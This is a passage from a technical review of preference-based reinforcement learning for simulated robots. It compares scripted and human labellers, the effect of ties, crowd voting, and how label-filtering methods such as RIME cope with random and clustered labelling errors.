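| Quadruped, PEBBLE | 620 ± 194 | 743 ± 107 | 776 ± 66 | 623 ± 200 |
| Quadruped, MRN | 683 ± 182 | 667 ± 298 | 653 ± 151 | 526 ± 234 |
| Quadruped, RIME | 678 ± 33 | 784 ± 57 | 756 ± 116 | 688 ± 131 |
| Walker, PEBBLE | 877 ± 44 | 931 ± 18 | 904 ± 27 | 763 ± 166 |
| Walker, MRN | 914 ± 52 | 943 ± 14 | 920 ± 49 | 882 ± 20 |
| Walker, RIME | 959 ± 3 | 955 ± 1 | 951 ± 16 | 952 ± 2 |

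PEBBLE scored 123 points higher on Quadruped with Equal than with the oracle, but five runs are too few to establish a difference of that size when scores vary so much. The standard error of the difference is about 99, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −120 to +360. On its own, this result is compatible with a large benefit from ties or modest harm.

The rest of the table gives some support to the finding in B-Pref. RIME gained 106 points from Equal on Quadruped, about 3.6 standard errors, and PEBBLE gained 53 on Walker, about 2.5 standard errors. MRN gained nothing on Quadruped, and RIME had little room to improve on Walker. With this many comparisons in one table, a few are likely to look convincing by chance. But the original finding came from twice as many runs, and PEBBLE's results are in the same direction on both walking tasks. Ties probably help PEBBLE on these tasks,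 though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

One possible explanation is that the Equal teacher can answer "about the same" as well as "better" or "worse", so its labels carry information about the size of gaps that the oracle's labels lack. If the true returns are 30.00 and 30.01, the oracle's label still pushes the fitted returns apart, while a tie pulls them together.

Another possibility is that the oracle's answers on close pairs harm training. The winner may depend on a tiny difference in speed, and a network trained on only a couple of thousand labels may fit that difference by relying on an irrelevant feature, such as the position of one leg. The Enduro agent drove well despite such close choices, but it had plenty of other labels on the events that mattered.

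Skip could help to decide between these explanations, because it gives no ties. Lee and colleagues describe it in their results as skipping pairs with similar behaviours, but the program discards a pair only if both segments' returns fall below a threshold. The two descriptions overlap on the walking tasks, where rewards are never negative. With a threshold of 3, for example, any pair that Skip discards has both returns between 0 and 3, so they differ by less than 3 and Equal would call a tie at the same threshold. But Equal also calls a tie between returns of 30 and 31, where Skip picks a winner.

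If Skip really helps, the information in ties can't be the only source of improvement, and removing the oracle's answers on some poor pairs must also be useful. But Skip should seldom discard pairs on Quadruped once the agent walks well. Under the reward formula that Cao and colleagues give, a robot that stands upright without moving earns 0.5 per step, or 25 in a segment. To earn less than 3, it has to be nearly upside down or moving backwards. The pairs that Skip discards are probably more common early in training, when a few misleading labels could do more damage. A better test would be a teacher that discards every pair that Equal calls a tie. If it did as well as Equal, the benefit would come from removing the oracle's close choices. If it did worse, the ties themselves would be informative.

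### Uncertain pairs and ties

The way the program chooses pairs affects how many ties it gets. Lee and colleagues compared several methods for PEBBLE on Quadruped. The simplest draws pairs at random. Two others choose pairs whose outcome is uncertain, either because three reward networks give differing predictions of the winner or because a single network's prediction is close to 50%. A fourth chooses segments that are as different from each other as possible.

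With the Equal teacher and 2,000 comparisons, choosing uncertain pairs produced more ties than the other methods and still led to higher returns. Choosing a varied set of pairs was no better than drawing pairs at random, and it took longer.

One should expect more ties. A prediction of 50% means that the two fitted returns are equal, and if the fit is roughly right, the true returns are close as well. Networks also tend to disagree more about close pairs, because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. If three networks estimate the gap in returns at −1, 0 and 1, they give the first segment a 27%, 50% and 73% chance of winning, which is a large disagreement. If they estimate it at 6, 8 and 10, the estimates are further apart, but all three chances are above 99%, so the predictions barely differ.

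The higher returns make sense because a label is useful only if it changes the fit. If the fitted gap is 4 and the teacher confirms the expected winner, the label pushes the fit with a force of 0.018. If the fitted gap is 0 and the teacher prefers either segment, the force is 0.5, about 28 times as much. A few clear answers on undecided pairs can therefore change the fit more than many answers that the network already predicts. Ties can also help when networks disagree, because they pull fitted gaps of −1 and 1 towards zero, but they have no effect on a network whose fitted gap is already zero.

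This may also partly explain why Equal beat the oracle. In the main experiments, both algorithms chose pairs by disagreement, so the oracle had to pick winners in unusually many close pairs. If so, Equal's advantage should shrink when the program draws pairs at random. Choosing by disagreement would also hurt Stoc, which answers close pairs almost at random, while Mistake has the same error rate for every pair. Lee and colleagues tested these selection methods on one robot, and Christiano and colleagues had found that choosing by disagreement was worse than random choice on some tasks.

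### How closely the teachers resemble people

Giving each teacher one flaw makes that flaw's effect easy to see, but a real rater may forget the start of a clip, call ties and press the wrong key in the same session. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps none of the teachers matches real behaviour exactly, and suggest combining them. The combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects. For example, a rater who calls ties on close pairs has fewer chances to misjudge them.

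The settings don't come from measurements of people either. The 10% mistake rate happens to match the upper end of the range that Ibarz and colleagues found in their human data, but there is no such comparison for the discount of 0.9 or the threshold of 10%. Cheng and colleagues list the difference between B-Pref's errors and human errors as a limitation of their own work. They think success with several scripted teachers makes success with people more likely, but does not replace research into more realistic errors.

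All the teachers judge by the true reward, although Myopic neglects the start of the clip. People may use a different standard. Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to compare clips of a robot arm opening a window, and displayed the total reward above each clip as a guide. In some comparisons, most of the volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower total because the other movement looked clumsy or indirect. Their answers would count as mistakes in B-Pref, but unlike the Mistake teacher's errors, they are consistently biased in one direction.

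B-Pref's tasks also limit what it can show because their rewards are dense. Two clips rarely have exactly the same return, so B-Pref can't show what happens in a game where points are as scarce as in Montezuma's Revenge.

Researchers still use the benchmark's teachers in 2026. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) group simulated users by taste and train one policy per group. They adapted the five flaws to users who rate single clips as good or bad, and picked one flaw at random for each label. Their version of Skip drops labels at random, regardless of the return. At the two noise levels they tried, which changed 16% and 28% of the labels, their method mostly kept its advantage over the alternatives. Mixing flaws within one user's labels is more realistic, but each label still has only one flaw, and the researchers again chose the settings.

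Kim and colleagues' version of Stoc also shows that the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. They score clips from 0 to 1, and an error-free user calls a clip good if it scores above 0.5. With β = 1, the chance of calling a clip good is the logistic function of its score minus 0.5. Even a clip with a perfect score has only a 62% chance of the right label, so β = 1, which causes few errors on Button Press, makes the labels close to random here.

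## A crowd of 2,033 people judging simulated walkers

The settings of B-Pref's scripted teachers don't come from measurements of people, so the benchmark doesn't show how an agent would perform with real raters. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) paid 2,033 people in 46 countries to compare clips of a simulated walking robot, then trained some agents on the crowd's labels and others on an oracle's.

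*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors. In the human experiment in *LEMUR* (2026), the authors still did the labelling themselves.

### Fifty votes on every pair

Metcalf and colleagues trained the two-legged Walker robot on three tasks (stand, walk and run) for 500,000 steps each. The agent spent the first 10,000 steps of each task moving at random and exploring without reward. Labelling then took place in ten rounds, 20,000 steps apart, from step 10,000 to step 190,000. After the last round, the reward function stayed fixed for the rest of training.

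In each round, the program picked 200 pairs of clips on which its reward networks disagreed, and 50 people judged each pair. They could prefer the first clip, prefer the second, call the clips equally good or answer "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label. At most 27 pairs in any round had a "cannot tell" majority and were dropped, and training used 100 of the remaining pairs. The crowd gave about 280,000 answers in all. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so the data can't show how often a person would change their answer to the same pair.

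The instructions for walk came from Christiano and colleagues. The first priority was for the centre of the robot, the joint where its three limbs meet, to move to the right. If the two robots were roughly tied on that, the one with the higher centre won. Metcalf and colleagues wrote similar instructions for stand and run. The oracle instead compared the clips by the benchmark's own reward for the task.

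To score an agent, Metcalf and colleagues divided its return under the reference reward by the return of an agent that had trained on the reference reward for equally long. They then averaged this ratio over a stretch of training:

| Stretch of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 steps after the first round | Crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
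| Start to last round | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The crowd's labels produced better agents after one round, about equally good ones over the whole labelling period, and worse ones after labelling ended. The robot had trained so briefly on run that an agent with the reference reward would also have learned little, so a score of 1.01 doesn't mean that the robot could run.

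The early lead is uncertain because the paper gives no spread for those figures. If the runs varied as much as they did over the whole labelling period, the leads on stand and walk are a little under two standard errors, and the lead on run is about half a standard error. The late gaps are much more certain. On stand, the gap is 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in each group. However, the ten runs on each task used human labels from the same collection, so a second crowd might produce somewhat different gaps.

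Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early lead to ties. In the first round, when the robot was still flailing, the crowd called some pairs ties, while the oracle always picked a winner. That round is the fairest comparison because both sets of labels cover the same 173 pairs (the other 27 had dropped out). Their explanation fits the B-Pref results, in which the Equal teacher sometimes did better than the oracle.

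### Did the comparisons get harder?

Late in training, the crowd-trained agents' scores rose on walk and run and hardly moved on stand, while the oracle-trained agents' scores rose further. Metcalf and colleagues nevertheless describe the resulting gap as a drop in the crowd-trained agents' performance. They suggest that people guide the agent less well once its behaviour resembles the target. A person may see no difference between two decent walks, but the oracle still favours the one that earned 2% more.

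If that were the whole story, votes should have split more and more evenly as training went on. Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for many raters who sort items into categories. It doesn't require the same people to judge every item, which suits a crowd. Write P̄ for the chance that two raters of the same pair gave the same answer, averaged over all pairs. Write Pₑ for the chance that they would do so if everybody answered at random in the crowd's overall proportions. Then

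$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 if all raters agree on every pair and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose 40% of answers favour the first clip, 40% favour the second, 15% are ties and 5% are "cannot tell". Two raters would agree by chance 34.5% of the time (the sum of the squared shares). A kappa of 0.1 would mean they agree about 41% of the time, and a kappa of 0.45 about 64%.

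In the experiment, kappa was about 0.1 in the first round and 0.45 in the last, across all three tasks, and ties became slightly rarer. Even careful raters could have produced the low initial value, since they also disagree when comparing two robots flailing on the floor. The rise suggests that the comparisons became easier. Metcalf and colleagues also conclude this when they discuss the votes, although they write in their list of main findings that the task became more challenging.

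The original explanation could still hold for walk and run. By the eighth round, those tasks had about as many pairs with low agreement as with high agreement. Perhaps the easy pairs, in which one robot stumbled, raised the average while the choice between two good gaits got harder. But on stand, where the crowd-trained agent fell furthest behind, most pairs had high agreement by then.

The match between the crowd's labels and the oracle's gives the explanation only partial support too. In the first round, the two gave the same label on 71% of pairs for stand, 75% for walk and 58% for run. The match dropped in the second round, by a lot on stand and run and by less on walk. In the last two rounds it fell again on walk, as the explanation predicts, but rose slightly on stand and run. (The 58% on run doesn't mean that the crowd preferred the wrong clip in the other 42% of pairs. Since the oracle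 never called a tie, every tie by the crowd counted as a mismatch.)

The timing allows another explanation. The gap opened after step 190,000, when labelling had stopped and the agent still had 310,000 steps to go. Ibarz and colleagues found in Atari experiments that an agent trained on a frozen reward function can discover behaviour that the function scores too highly. The crowd's labels may have left more such errors in the reward function than the oracle's did, even if the late labels were no worse than the early ones. Further rounds of labelling after step 190,000 would help test this explanation, because raters could then mark down the new behaviour.

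### What a majority vote hides

Individual slips are an unlikely cause of the gap, because voting removes nearly all of them. If each rater picks the better clip 60% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody calls a tie, at least 26 of the 50 raters pick the better clip in 90% of votes. If each rater is right 70% of the time, that rises to 99.8%. When the crowd's majority clearly contradicts the oracle, the likely reason is therefore something the raters share, such as an illusion created by the camera angle or a different idea of good walking. Because voting removes most individual slips, the experiment also can't show how much harm one careless rater would do.

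Voting also hides how strongly the crowd preferred the winner. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a vote of 30 to 20 implies a reward gap of about 0.4, and a vote of 45 to 5 implies a gap of about 2.2. Both votes produce the same label, (1, 0), as would an oracle that always picked the option the crowd preferred.

### What the crowd was judging

On the walk task, the raters' instructions differ from the reference reward. Cao and colleagues give the reward as a posture score multiplied by a term that rises with forward speed up to 1 metre per second, so going faster than that adds no reward. The raters, however, had to put movement to the right first.

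In clip A, which lasts 50 steps, the robot walks perfectly upright at 1 metre per second and earns 50. In clip B, which is the same length, it moves at 2 metres per second but leans forward a little. With the vertical component of its torso's direction at 0.8 and its height unchanged, it earns 48.75. The oracle prefers A, while a rater who follows the instructions prefers B. Below 1 metre per second the two standards mostly agree, because both favour the faster of two equally upright robots. They diverge once the robot reaches that speed, which could explain why the match on walk fell in the last two rounds, but not its smaller drop in the second.

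The trained agents fit this account. Metcalf and colleagues note that the gait learned from the crowd's walk labels is a run, with both feet off the ground at once. The reference reward doesn't penalise running itself, but a robot that leans or bounces to go faster loses some of its posture score.

Different instructions would have produced different labels from the same clips. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, tells raters of a similar walker to rate a robot lower if it slips or walks on one leg, even if it travels further than one with a normal gait. Christiano and colleagues tried to bring their reference rewards closer to the raters' standard by removing the penalty for large torques, because a person can't see torque in a video.

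Stand is harder to explain this way. Its reference reward is the posture score alone, weighted three quarters on torso height and one quarter on uprightness, so a score of 0.61 means the torso was often too low or too tilted. Raters might have agreed that a steady crouch is better than a wobbly upright stance. That would explain the high agreement between raters, the poor match with the oracle over most of training, and the low final score. Metcalf and colleagues don't test this, and a reward function that failed after labelling stopped could also have led to a crouch.

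The scoring favours the oracle in any case, because the same reward function generated the oracle's labels and scored the trained agents. An agent that learned exactly what the crowd preferred would lose points wherever those preferences differed from that reward. A second crowd, given the same instructions, could have compared the trained walkers instead.

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) includes a test that depends less on a reference reward. A person compared 1,000 pairs of clips of a drone attempting a powerloop, a vertical loop. Excluding 76 ties, the person agreed with a hand-written reward on only 60.7% of pairs. The policy trained on the person's labels still flew the loop, both in simulation and on a real drone. The paper attributes the poor agreement to the hand-written reward, which misses part of what an observer values in the manoeuvre. This explanation is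 reasonable, since mostly careless labels would be unlikely to produce a working loop.

Walkers may be an unusually bad case for human labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares human and scripted labels on seven sets of fixed recordings, so the clips don't change as the agent improves. The average score was 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with scripted ones. On one walker dataset, the score was 90.8 with human labels and 108.1 with scripted ones. On another, it was 59.4 with human labels and 66.3 with scripted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the hopping robot and the four robot-arm tasks, scores with human labels were within four points of those with scripted labels or slightly above them. Human labels therefore did worse on a walker even without any late rounds, though these results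 don't show whether people applied a different standard or found the clips harder to compare.

### Why contested pairs are worth keeping

When raters disagree, it is tempting to keep only the pairs on which most of them gave the same answer. Metcalf and colleagues tried this after the first round. They ranked the 173 usable pairs by how far the votes were from an even split, trained agents on the top 100, the bottom 100 or a random 100, and scored them as before:

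| Pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on the pairs with the least agreement gave the worst results on every task. This is to be expected, because a 26 to 24 vote could easily have gone the other way, yet it produces the same label as a unanimous one. Simulated errors that fall mostly on similar pairs imitate this pattern. But training on the pairs with the most agreement also gave worse results than training on random pairs for the stand and walk tasks, and its advantage on the run task was within a standard deviation.

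Discarding contested pairs can remove information about which behaviours are nearly equal. For example, raters might compare clips of a robot standing tall, a robot standing with slightly bent knees, and a robot on the floor. Nearly everyone prefers either standing robot to the fallen one, but raters disagree about which standing robot is better. If training uses only the two agreed pairs, the reward function must score both standing robots above the fallen one, but the gap between their own scores can be any size. It might score the bent robot barely higher than the fallen one, so an agent that had learned to stand with bent knees would get little credit for it. Including the contested pair as a tie would bring the two standing robots' scores closer together.

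Filtering by agreement also narrows the range of examples. The agreed pairs tend to contain one obviously worse clip, so the network learns to recognise failure but gets few comparisons between two half-decent attempts. Filtering also partly undoes the program's own selection of pairs that the networks can't yet rank.

Contested pairs are a problem mostly because of their labels, which record only the majority choice. Training could use the vote shares instead. A vote of 27 to 23 would become (0.54, 0.46) rather than (1, 0), and the loss for that pair would be smallest at a gap of 0.16. The network would then learn that the clips are nearly equal, whereas the majority label pushes them apart. Metcalf and colleagues did not try this.

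Their test also covers only the first round, when even the roughly 30 pairs with the most agreement among raters had a kappa of only about 0.5. A filter might work better in later rounds, when there are more clear votes to choose from. It might also work worse, if the raters agree on a standard that differs from the reference reward.

### Eight people who rated clips one at a time

Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to rate single clips instead of comparing two. Seven rated Reacher, in which a robot arm moves its tip to a target, and six rated Hopper, in which a one-legged robot hops forward. All but one of the eight had a background in computing. Each participant chose their own scale, which had 4 to 12 classes, and could skip any clip they were unsure about. For each person and task, the researchers used 100 ratings to fit five reward functions and trained an agent on each function.

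The participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. A simulated rater assigns each class a fixed range of returns, so it gives all clips within that range the same rating. Some of the participants' variation came from following instructions. On Reacher, they were told that slow, controlled movements were better than fast, unstable ones, so two clips with the same return could deserve different ratings.

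Kharyal and colleagues call the resulting loss of performance small. Their agents reached an average return of −27.7 on Reacher with human ratings, and −19.9 with simulated ratings in a separate experiment. The difference is modest but not negligible, at about a fifth of the range of returns in the clips that people rated (−45.0 to −2.9). The average clip earned −13.3, better than either group of agents, which suggests that learning from 100 ratings lowered returns more than switching from simulated to human ratings did.

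The method they used, R4, tolerates scattered ratings because of its loss function. The program takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by their fitted returns, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank R̂ and its rating c. If μ is the average rating that a clip would receive, the expected penalty is

$$E\big[(\hat R - c)^2\big] = (\hat R - \mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(c)$$

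The second term doesn't depend on the reward function, so the penalty is smallest when the rank equals the average rating. A clip that gets 2, 3 and 4 equally often counts as a 3. The fitted order is therefore right as long as better clips get higher ratings on average, however much individual ratings vary. (The derivation ignores the way in which noisy ratings affect which clips the program draws.)

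An older rating-based method did much worse with the same people's ratings, scoring −44.6 on Reacher, against −27.7 for R4, and 724 on Hopper, against 1,410. It pulls the fitted returns of all clips in a class towards the middle of a fixed band, so a clip in the wrong class distorts the fit directly. When Kharyal and colleagues moved a random share of the ratings up or down by one class in a simulated balancing task, R4 with 80% of its ratings moved did about as well as the older method with 10% moved.

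Averaging helps only with errors that cancel out. If a person consistently gives high ratings to slow movements that never quite reach the target, μ itself changes and the agent learns to be slow. Kharyal and colleagues also fitted a separate reward function to each person's ratings, so one participant's taste could not contradict another's. The walker crowd's votes were instead combined into a single label for each pair, and a minority of 20 out of 50 had no influence on it.

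## Filtering wrong labels with RIME, and errors that cluster on similar behaviours

Collecting fifty votes on every pair cancels out most individual mistakes, but few projects can afford it. With one label per pair, a program can still check each label against what the reward network has learned from the other labels. If the network gives clip A a 99.99% chance of winning and the rater chose B, the rater probably made a mistake. RIME, an algorithm that Cheng and colleagues built on top of PEBBLE, works this way. It handles mistakes fairly well when they are equally likely on every pair, but has more trouble when they cluster on similar clips, because the network's prediction for those pairs is close to 50% and gives little reason to doubt either answer.

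### How RIME sorts labels

Take a label that prefers one clip, and let p be the probability that the current network gives to that clip. The loss of the label is −ln p, so a label that contradicts a confident prediction has a high loss. Each time RIME updates the network, it sorts all the labels collected so far:

1. It trusts a label if the loss is below a moving threshold, and trains on it unchanged.
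2. It reverses a label if the loss is above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, which means that p is under 1 in 1,000.
3. It sets aside everything in between. Such a label can come back later if the network's prediction changes.

RIME relies on neural networks learning general patterns before they memorise individual examples. A network that has learned from hundreds of labels that walking is better than falling will have a high loss on an occasional label that marks a fall as better, as long as it hasn't memorised that label.

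The threshold comes from a short calculation. Suppose that no correct label has a loss above ρ. The network then gives the better clip a probability of at least e^−ρ, which leaves at most 1 − e^−ρ for the worse one. A wrong label must therefore have a loss of at least −ln(1 − e^−ρ). If ρ is 0.1, that is 2.35, so any threshold between 0.1 and 2.35 separates right from wrong perfectly. RIME uses an approximation of this bound plus an allowance:

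$$\tau = -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + w\,s$$

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels used in the last update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and the weight w falls from 3 to 1 during training. The allowance lets the filter accept more labels at the start. An untrained network gives each clip in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, so every label has a loss of 0.69, and a fixed threshold of 0.5 would reject them all. Cheng and colleagues tested fixed thresholds on Walker with a 30% mistake rate. The return was 98 with a fixed threshold of 0.5, 468 with the best fixed threshold, and 741 with the moving threshold.

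This kind of filter can preserve the reward network's early errors. If the network ranks a pair the wrong way round, the filter may set aside the correct label that would have fixed the mistake. RIME therefore gives the reward network a warm start, so that it doesn't begin learning from labels with random weights. Before the first comparison, PEBBLE's robot explores and earns an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. RIME trains the reward network to predict this exploration reward. The agent also keeps its estimates of long-term value from the exploration phase. PEBBLE discards them, and its performance then drops when training on the labels begins.

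### Results with random mistakes

These results use a scripted teacher that reverses 30% of its labels at random. In the Hammer task, a robot arm drives a screw into a wall.

| Task | PEBBLE | Dropping high losses | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 431 | 572 | 741 |
| Quadruped (return) | 165 | 295 | 301 |
| Button Press (success) | 22.0% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Hammer (success) | 8.6% | 37.6% | 58.5% |

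(The paper's main comparison gives PEBBLE 125 on Quadruped, but another table shows that this run had half as many labels as RIME. With equal numbers, PEBBLE scored 165.)

The middle column shows a simpler method, which gradually drops the labels with the highest losses, up to 30% of them. It achieved nearly all of RIME's improvement on Quadruped and Button Press, and about half of it on the other two tasks. However, its 30% limit was the true mistake rate, which RIME doesn't need and nobody would know with real raters.

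On Walker, where RIME had 1,000 labels, the filter did little by itself. Filtering without a warm start gave a return of 457, and a warm start without filtering gave 483, compared with 741 for both together. On Button Press, with 20,000 labels, filtering alone raised the success rate from 22% to 65%. Reversing labels instead of setting them aside added 48 points of return on Walker and 29 percentage points of success on Button Press.

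RIME still needs more labels as mistakes become more common. At a 30% mistake rate it used twice as many as at 10% on Walker, Quadruped and Button Press, and four times as many on Hammer (80,000 instead of 20,000). With the smaller numbers of labels it scored 493 on Walker, but on Quadruped and Hammer it did no better than PEBBLE. Perfect sorting would have corrected every wrong label, but RIME's 741 on Walker is well below the 959 it reached with an oracle, so its sorting is far from perfect. On Cheetah, a running robot, RIME was no better than PEBBLE on average over five mistake rates (602 against 605).

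At higher mistake rates, adding labels doesn't help much. With 45% of labels wrong on Walker, RIME scored 164 with 1,000 labels and 313 with 10,000. Right labels outnumber wrong ones by only ten in every hundred, so the network's first predictions are often wrong, and the filter then tends to keep the labels that agree with them.

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with five students who knew nothing about robotics, telling them only that a one-legged robot should learn to do backflips. The students judged pairs from RIME and PEBBLE in shuffled order, so they could not tell which algorithm they were training. Each agent learned from 100 labels from one student. Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted a hand-written backflip reward, but the RIME agents still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed the PEBBLE agents.

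That is surprising, because RIME failed on Cheetah with ten times as many labels when 40% of them were random mistakes. Many of the students' apparent mistakes were probably choices between two similar attempts, or sensible choices by a standard that the hand-written reward doesn't include. The warm start may also explain much of the advantage over PEBBLE, since a filter can do very little with only 100 labels.

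### Why the filter fails on close pairs

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) studies raters whose chance of making a mistake depends on the pair they are comparing. N(A, B) is the probability that the rater reports the reverse of the true preference between clips A and B. For the scripted Mistake teacher, N is the same for every pair. Under feature-dependent noise, N varies with what the clips contain.

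A loss-based filter works well on clear pairs and badly on close ones:

| Probability given to the better clip | Loss of a right label | Loss of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.0005 | 7.60 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 55% | 0.60 | 0.80 |

RIME reverses the wrong label in the top row and sets aside those in the next two. In the bottom row, the right and wrong labels have almost the same loss. At a 30% mistake rate, the threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker, so RIME would keep either label there. On Button Press it settled at 0.71, so RIME would keep only the label that agrees with the network. This helps if the network already ranks the better clip higher, but if it ranks the worse clip higher, RIME keeps the wrong label and sets aside the right one.

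No threshold solves this problem. If correct labels can have losses as high as 0.80, the bound above guarantees only that wrong labels have losses of at least 0.60, so the two ranges overlap. The ranges overlap when ρ exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss of either label on a pair predicted at 50%.

### When errors on close pairs do harm

Some of these errors hardly matter. If two gaits earn 0.90 and 0.92 per step, their returns over 50 steps differ by only 1, and a rater may easily choose the worse one. An agent that then adopts the worse gait loses about 2% of its return.

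A rater who guesses on close pairs affects the inferred reward very differently from one who reliably gets them wrong. Suppose clips A, B and C have returns of 2, 1 and 0, and all three pairs come up equally often. The rater always prefers A to C but has trouble comparing A with B and B with C.

If the rater guesses on the neighbouring pairs, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts A about 0.76 above B, and B about 0.76 above C. The order is right because of the label on the clear pair. If the rater always reverses the neighbouring pairs, the labels form a cycle (B over A, C over B, A over C), so the wrong labels cancel out the right one and the fit gives all three clips the same return. If these reversed pairs each come up twice as often as the clear pair, the fit reverses the whole order.

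Algorithms that ask about uncertain pairs make this last case more likely because they collect many close comparisons. Training is probably most vulnerable early on. A robot progresses from flailing to crawling to walking by small improvements, so labels that consistently reverse small differences can set it back at every stage.

Two clips can also look alike but have very different returns. If a ball crosses the goal line in one clip and stops just short of it in the other, a rater may miss the only difference that matters. These mistakes also cluster on similar pairs, but they are as harmful as mistakes on pairs where the better clip is obvious.

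### Clustered errors in simulation

Li and colleagues built several scripted teachers whose mistakes cluster in different ways:

- Similarity errors become more likely as the distance between the two clips shrinks. One version measures the distance between the recorded states and actions, and another uses a compressed description of each clip from a neural network.
- Magnitude errors depend on how much the clips differ in the size of some feature. For the walking robots, this is the torque at the joints, because violent movements can be hard to judge.
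- Margin errors fall on the pairs whose returns the reward network currently predicts to be closest.
- Hybrid errors combine the margin rule with one of the others, so they fall on pairs that are both similar (or violent) and undecided.

Early in training, the network predicts nearly even odds for nearly every pair, so margin errors can fall on pairs with a large true gap. It would learn most from the labels on these pairs.

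The teachers can mislabel similar clips more often than a confused person would. Somebody who can't tell two clips apart is still right half the time, but the similarity formula reverses the label with a probability of up to 100%, and margin errors always reverse it. The teachers also can't rate two clips as equal.

This table gives RIME's final return, averaged over five runs, at four mistake rates. "Random" is the ordinary Mistake teacher, and the similarity rows use the distance between states and actions.

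| Task | Errors | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Random | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| | Similarity | 777 | 658 | 517 | 360 |
| | Magnitude | 905 | 723 | 625 | 271 |
| | Margin | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |
| | Similarity hybrid | 762 | 660 | 369 | 170 |
| Cheetah | Random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| | Similarity | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| | Magnitude | 642 | 594 | 440 | 114 |
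| | Margin | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| | Similarity hybrid | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |
| Quadruped | Random | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |
| | Similarity | 443 | 278 | 214 | 89 |
| | Magnitude | 568 | 419 | 216 | 107 |
| | Margin | 460 | 340 | 195 | 120 |
| | Similarity hybrid | 326 | 231 | 156 | 91 |

The standard deviations are often between 100 and 200, so many of these differences could be due to chance, but the pattern by task is clearer. Across all eight kinds of non-random error in the paper, RIME did worse than it did with random errors in 30 of 32 comparisons on Cheetah and 24 of 32 on Quadruped, but in only 11 of 32 on Walker. The large drops on Cheetah at 30% and 40% are much larger than the spread between runs.

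One of the eight kinds was designed to defeat RIME. This teacher knows the true preferences and reverses the labels whose wrong version has the lowest loss. On Cheetah, it cut the return to 26 at a 40% error rate. But on Walker, RIME did better with this teacher than with random mistakes at every error rate. A wrong label can pass the filter and still do little damage, which would be expected if most such labels are for pairs with only a small difference in true reward.

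### Where unfiltered methods did better

Li and colleagues ran the same tests with three algorithms that don't filter: PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF. Results on Cheetah suggest that the filter itself can turn fairly harmless errors into harmful ones:

| Algorithm | Errors | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | Random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| RIME | Similarity hybrid | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |
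| PEBBLE | Random | 635 | 584 | 466 | 234 |
| PEBBLE | Similarity hybrid | 672 | 634 | 514 | 280 |

RIME did worse with clustered errors than with random ones at every error rate, while PEBBLE did at least as well. At error rates of 30% and 40%, PEBBLE's lead over RIME with hybrid errors was about three standard errors. There was a similar reversal on Hammer, where RIME's return was 2,616 and PEBBLE's 1,608 with 20% random errors, but RIME's was 1,066 and PEBBLE's 2,023 with 20% similarity errors.

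This doesn't hold everywhere. On Quadruped, RIME beat PEBBLE in 28 of 32 combinations of error type and rate, and on Button Press it was usually far ahead. With 10% margin errors on Button Press, for example, RIME's return was 3,215 and PEBBLE's was 2,445. Margin errors pushed RIME below PEBBLE there only at the 40% rate, where their returns were 68 and 293.

The paper's summary is less favourable to RIME than the paper's own figures. The summary reports that RIME is not consistently the best method in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. By final return, an unfiltered method came first in 26 of 32 cases on Cheetah, 16 on Walker and 9 on Quadruped (81%, 50% and 28%). Even these counts favour the unfiltered side, because they include wins by any of three unfiltered methods. PEBBLE alone beat RIME in 19, 11 and 4 cases, respectively.

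Two things make this comparison less certain. Margin errors depend on each algorithm's own predictions, so RIME and PEBBLE did not receive the same wrong labels. RIME also performed much worse on Walker than in the original experiments. With 1,000 labels and 30% random mistakes, Li and colleagues measured a return of 363, where Cheng and colleagues had reported 741. PEBBLE scored higher in the newer runs, at 535, even though RIME was meant to handle this kind of mistake, but the difference was within the spread between runs.

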